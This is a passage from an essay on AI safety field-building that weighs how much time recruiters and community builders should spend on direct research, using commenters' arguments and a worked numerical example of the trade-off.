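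Nanda, however, generally recommends getting some experience in AI safety before founding an organisation. He applies this to field-building organisations too, though he considers starting one a bit less risky than starting a research group. He doesn't object to a newcomer founding something with an experienced partner, and struggles to think of an organisation that went well without someone experienced.

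A partnership of this kind looks like the best answer, because somebody in a programme has to judge which research is worth doing, but the person who arranges the housing doesn't. A programme can be well run and still choose research poorly. The commenter who accused MATS of favouring useless problems also called it the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have compared the results of programmes led by researchers with those of other programmes.

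### How much time to spend keeping up

Research experience becomes outdated, so a recruiter also has to decide how much time to spend keeping up with the field. In 2022, an effective altruist started a debate by proposing that community builders spend at least 20% of their time learning in detail what direct work needs. That could mean a day a week, ten weeks a year or one year in five. They could do some direct work, read about it or, better still, talk to the people who do it. The 20% was a guess, and the proposer found 12% or 30% plausible too.

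A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that keeping up with new directions in AI safety research almost never changed a decision. For years, safety researchers had described the people they wanted to hire in much the same way: very smart and hardworking, sympathetic to the team's goals, and extremely gifted in a field like maths or computer science. The grantmaker spent perhaps 5–10% of the week keeping up, and considered this enough. But the grantmaker had studied the main problems at length early in the job, and thought most people who skipped this step were making a mistake.

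Someone who managed a team objected that giving up a fifth of the week takes far more from a person's main work than it seems to. After meetings and other duties, staff may have only 30–60% of their time left for their top priority, and senior staff have the least. Losing 20 percentage points would cut that time by a third for someone who has 60% and by two thirds for someone who has 30%. To make up for the loss, the remaining work would have to become 50% more valuable in the first case and three times as valuable in the second. The manager preferred to spend 3–5% of the time talking to leading people in the field, and thought it would be good for more people to do a few years of direct work before taking up community building.

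The proposer guessed that 80,000 Hours would have about 30% more impact if its staff knew twice as much about direct work. Even if spending a fifth of the week on direct work doubled their knowledge, that gain would not cover the manager's losses. It would be just enough for someone with the whole week free, who needs a gain of 25%. The proposer came to think that the share of time spent on direct work should depend on how far-reaching a person's decisions are, and that more than half was reasonable for student organisers.

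The grantmaker's main point holds up less well now than the manager's. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A recruiter who stopped following the research in 2022 could still be looking for people to run those experiments. But recruiters could probably learn about this change from a few conversations a year, so it doesn't show that they need to spend a full day a week on research.

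### Research that attracts recruits

Good direct work can bring people into the field without a separate recruiting effort. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, which set off a wide public debate and probably introduced many policymakers to the main questions in AI governance. Kidd says that *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, convinced him that AI was the most pressing of these risks and that he should work on it immediately. For someone exceptionally good at direct work, doing that work may be the best way to build the field. 80,000 Hours adds that such a person still needs to pay some attention to field-building, since an academic who cares little for mentoring won't develop many researchers.

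Doing research can also make a recruiter more convincing. One commenter on *Community builders spend too much time community building* thought students who do more than outreach can talk sincerely about their own experience, so their invitation doesn't sound like a Ponzi scheme. The commenter accepted that 15 hours of outreach a week achieve more than three times as much as five, but thought the benefits of other activities would usually outweigh this.

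The formula for M ignores both effects because it treats research and recruiting only as competing uses of the same hours. To include the first effect, suppose a year of someone's research also attracts recruits who add *a* years of equally good research. Leaving research for a year then means losing 1 + *a* years of research instead of one, so M has to be divided by 1 + *a*. For the organiser with eight entrants a year, M falls from 2.6 to 1.7 if *a* is 0.5, and to 1, the break-even point, if *a* is 1.6. For most papers *a* must be close to zero, since few readers change careers because of one. It could be well above one for a researcher who opens up a new topic or trains many students.

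Because of the second effect, the best choice may be a mix of recruiting and research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of recruiting is worth two years of research if the recruiter does no research, and three if they spend at least a quarter of their time on research.

| Share of the year spent on research | Research done | Research from recruits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
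| A quarter | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recruiter does better by spending a quarter of the year on research than by recruiting full-time, even though comparing the first and last rows gives an M of 2, which favors full-time recruiting. This holds only if the research makes their recruiting at least 17% more valuable. If it made recruiting only 10% more valuable, the mixture would produce 1.9 and full-time recruiting would be better.
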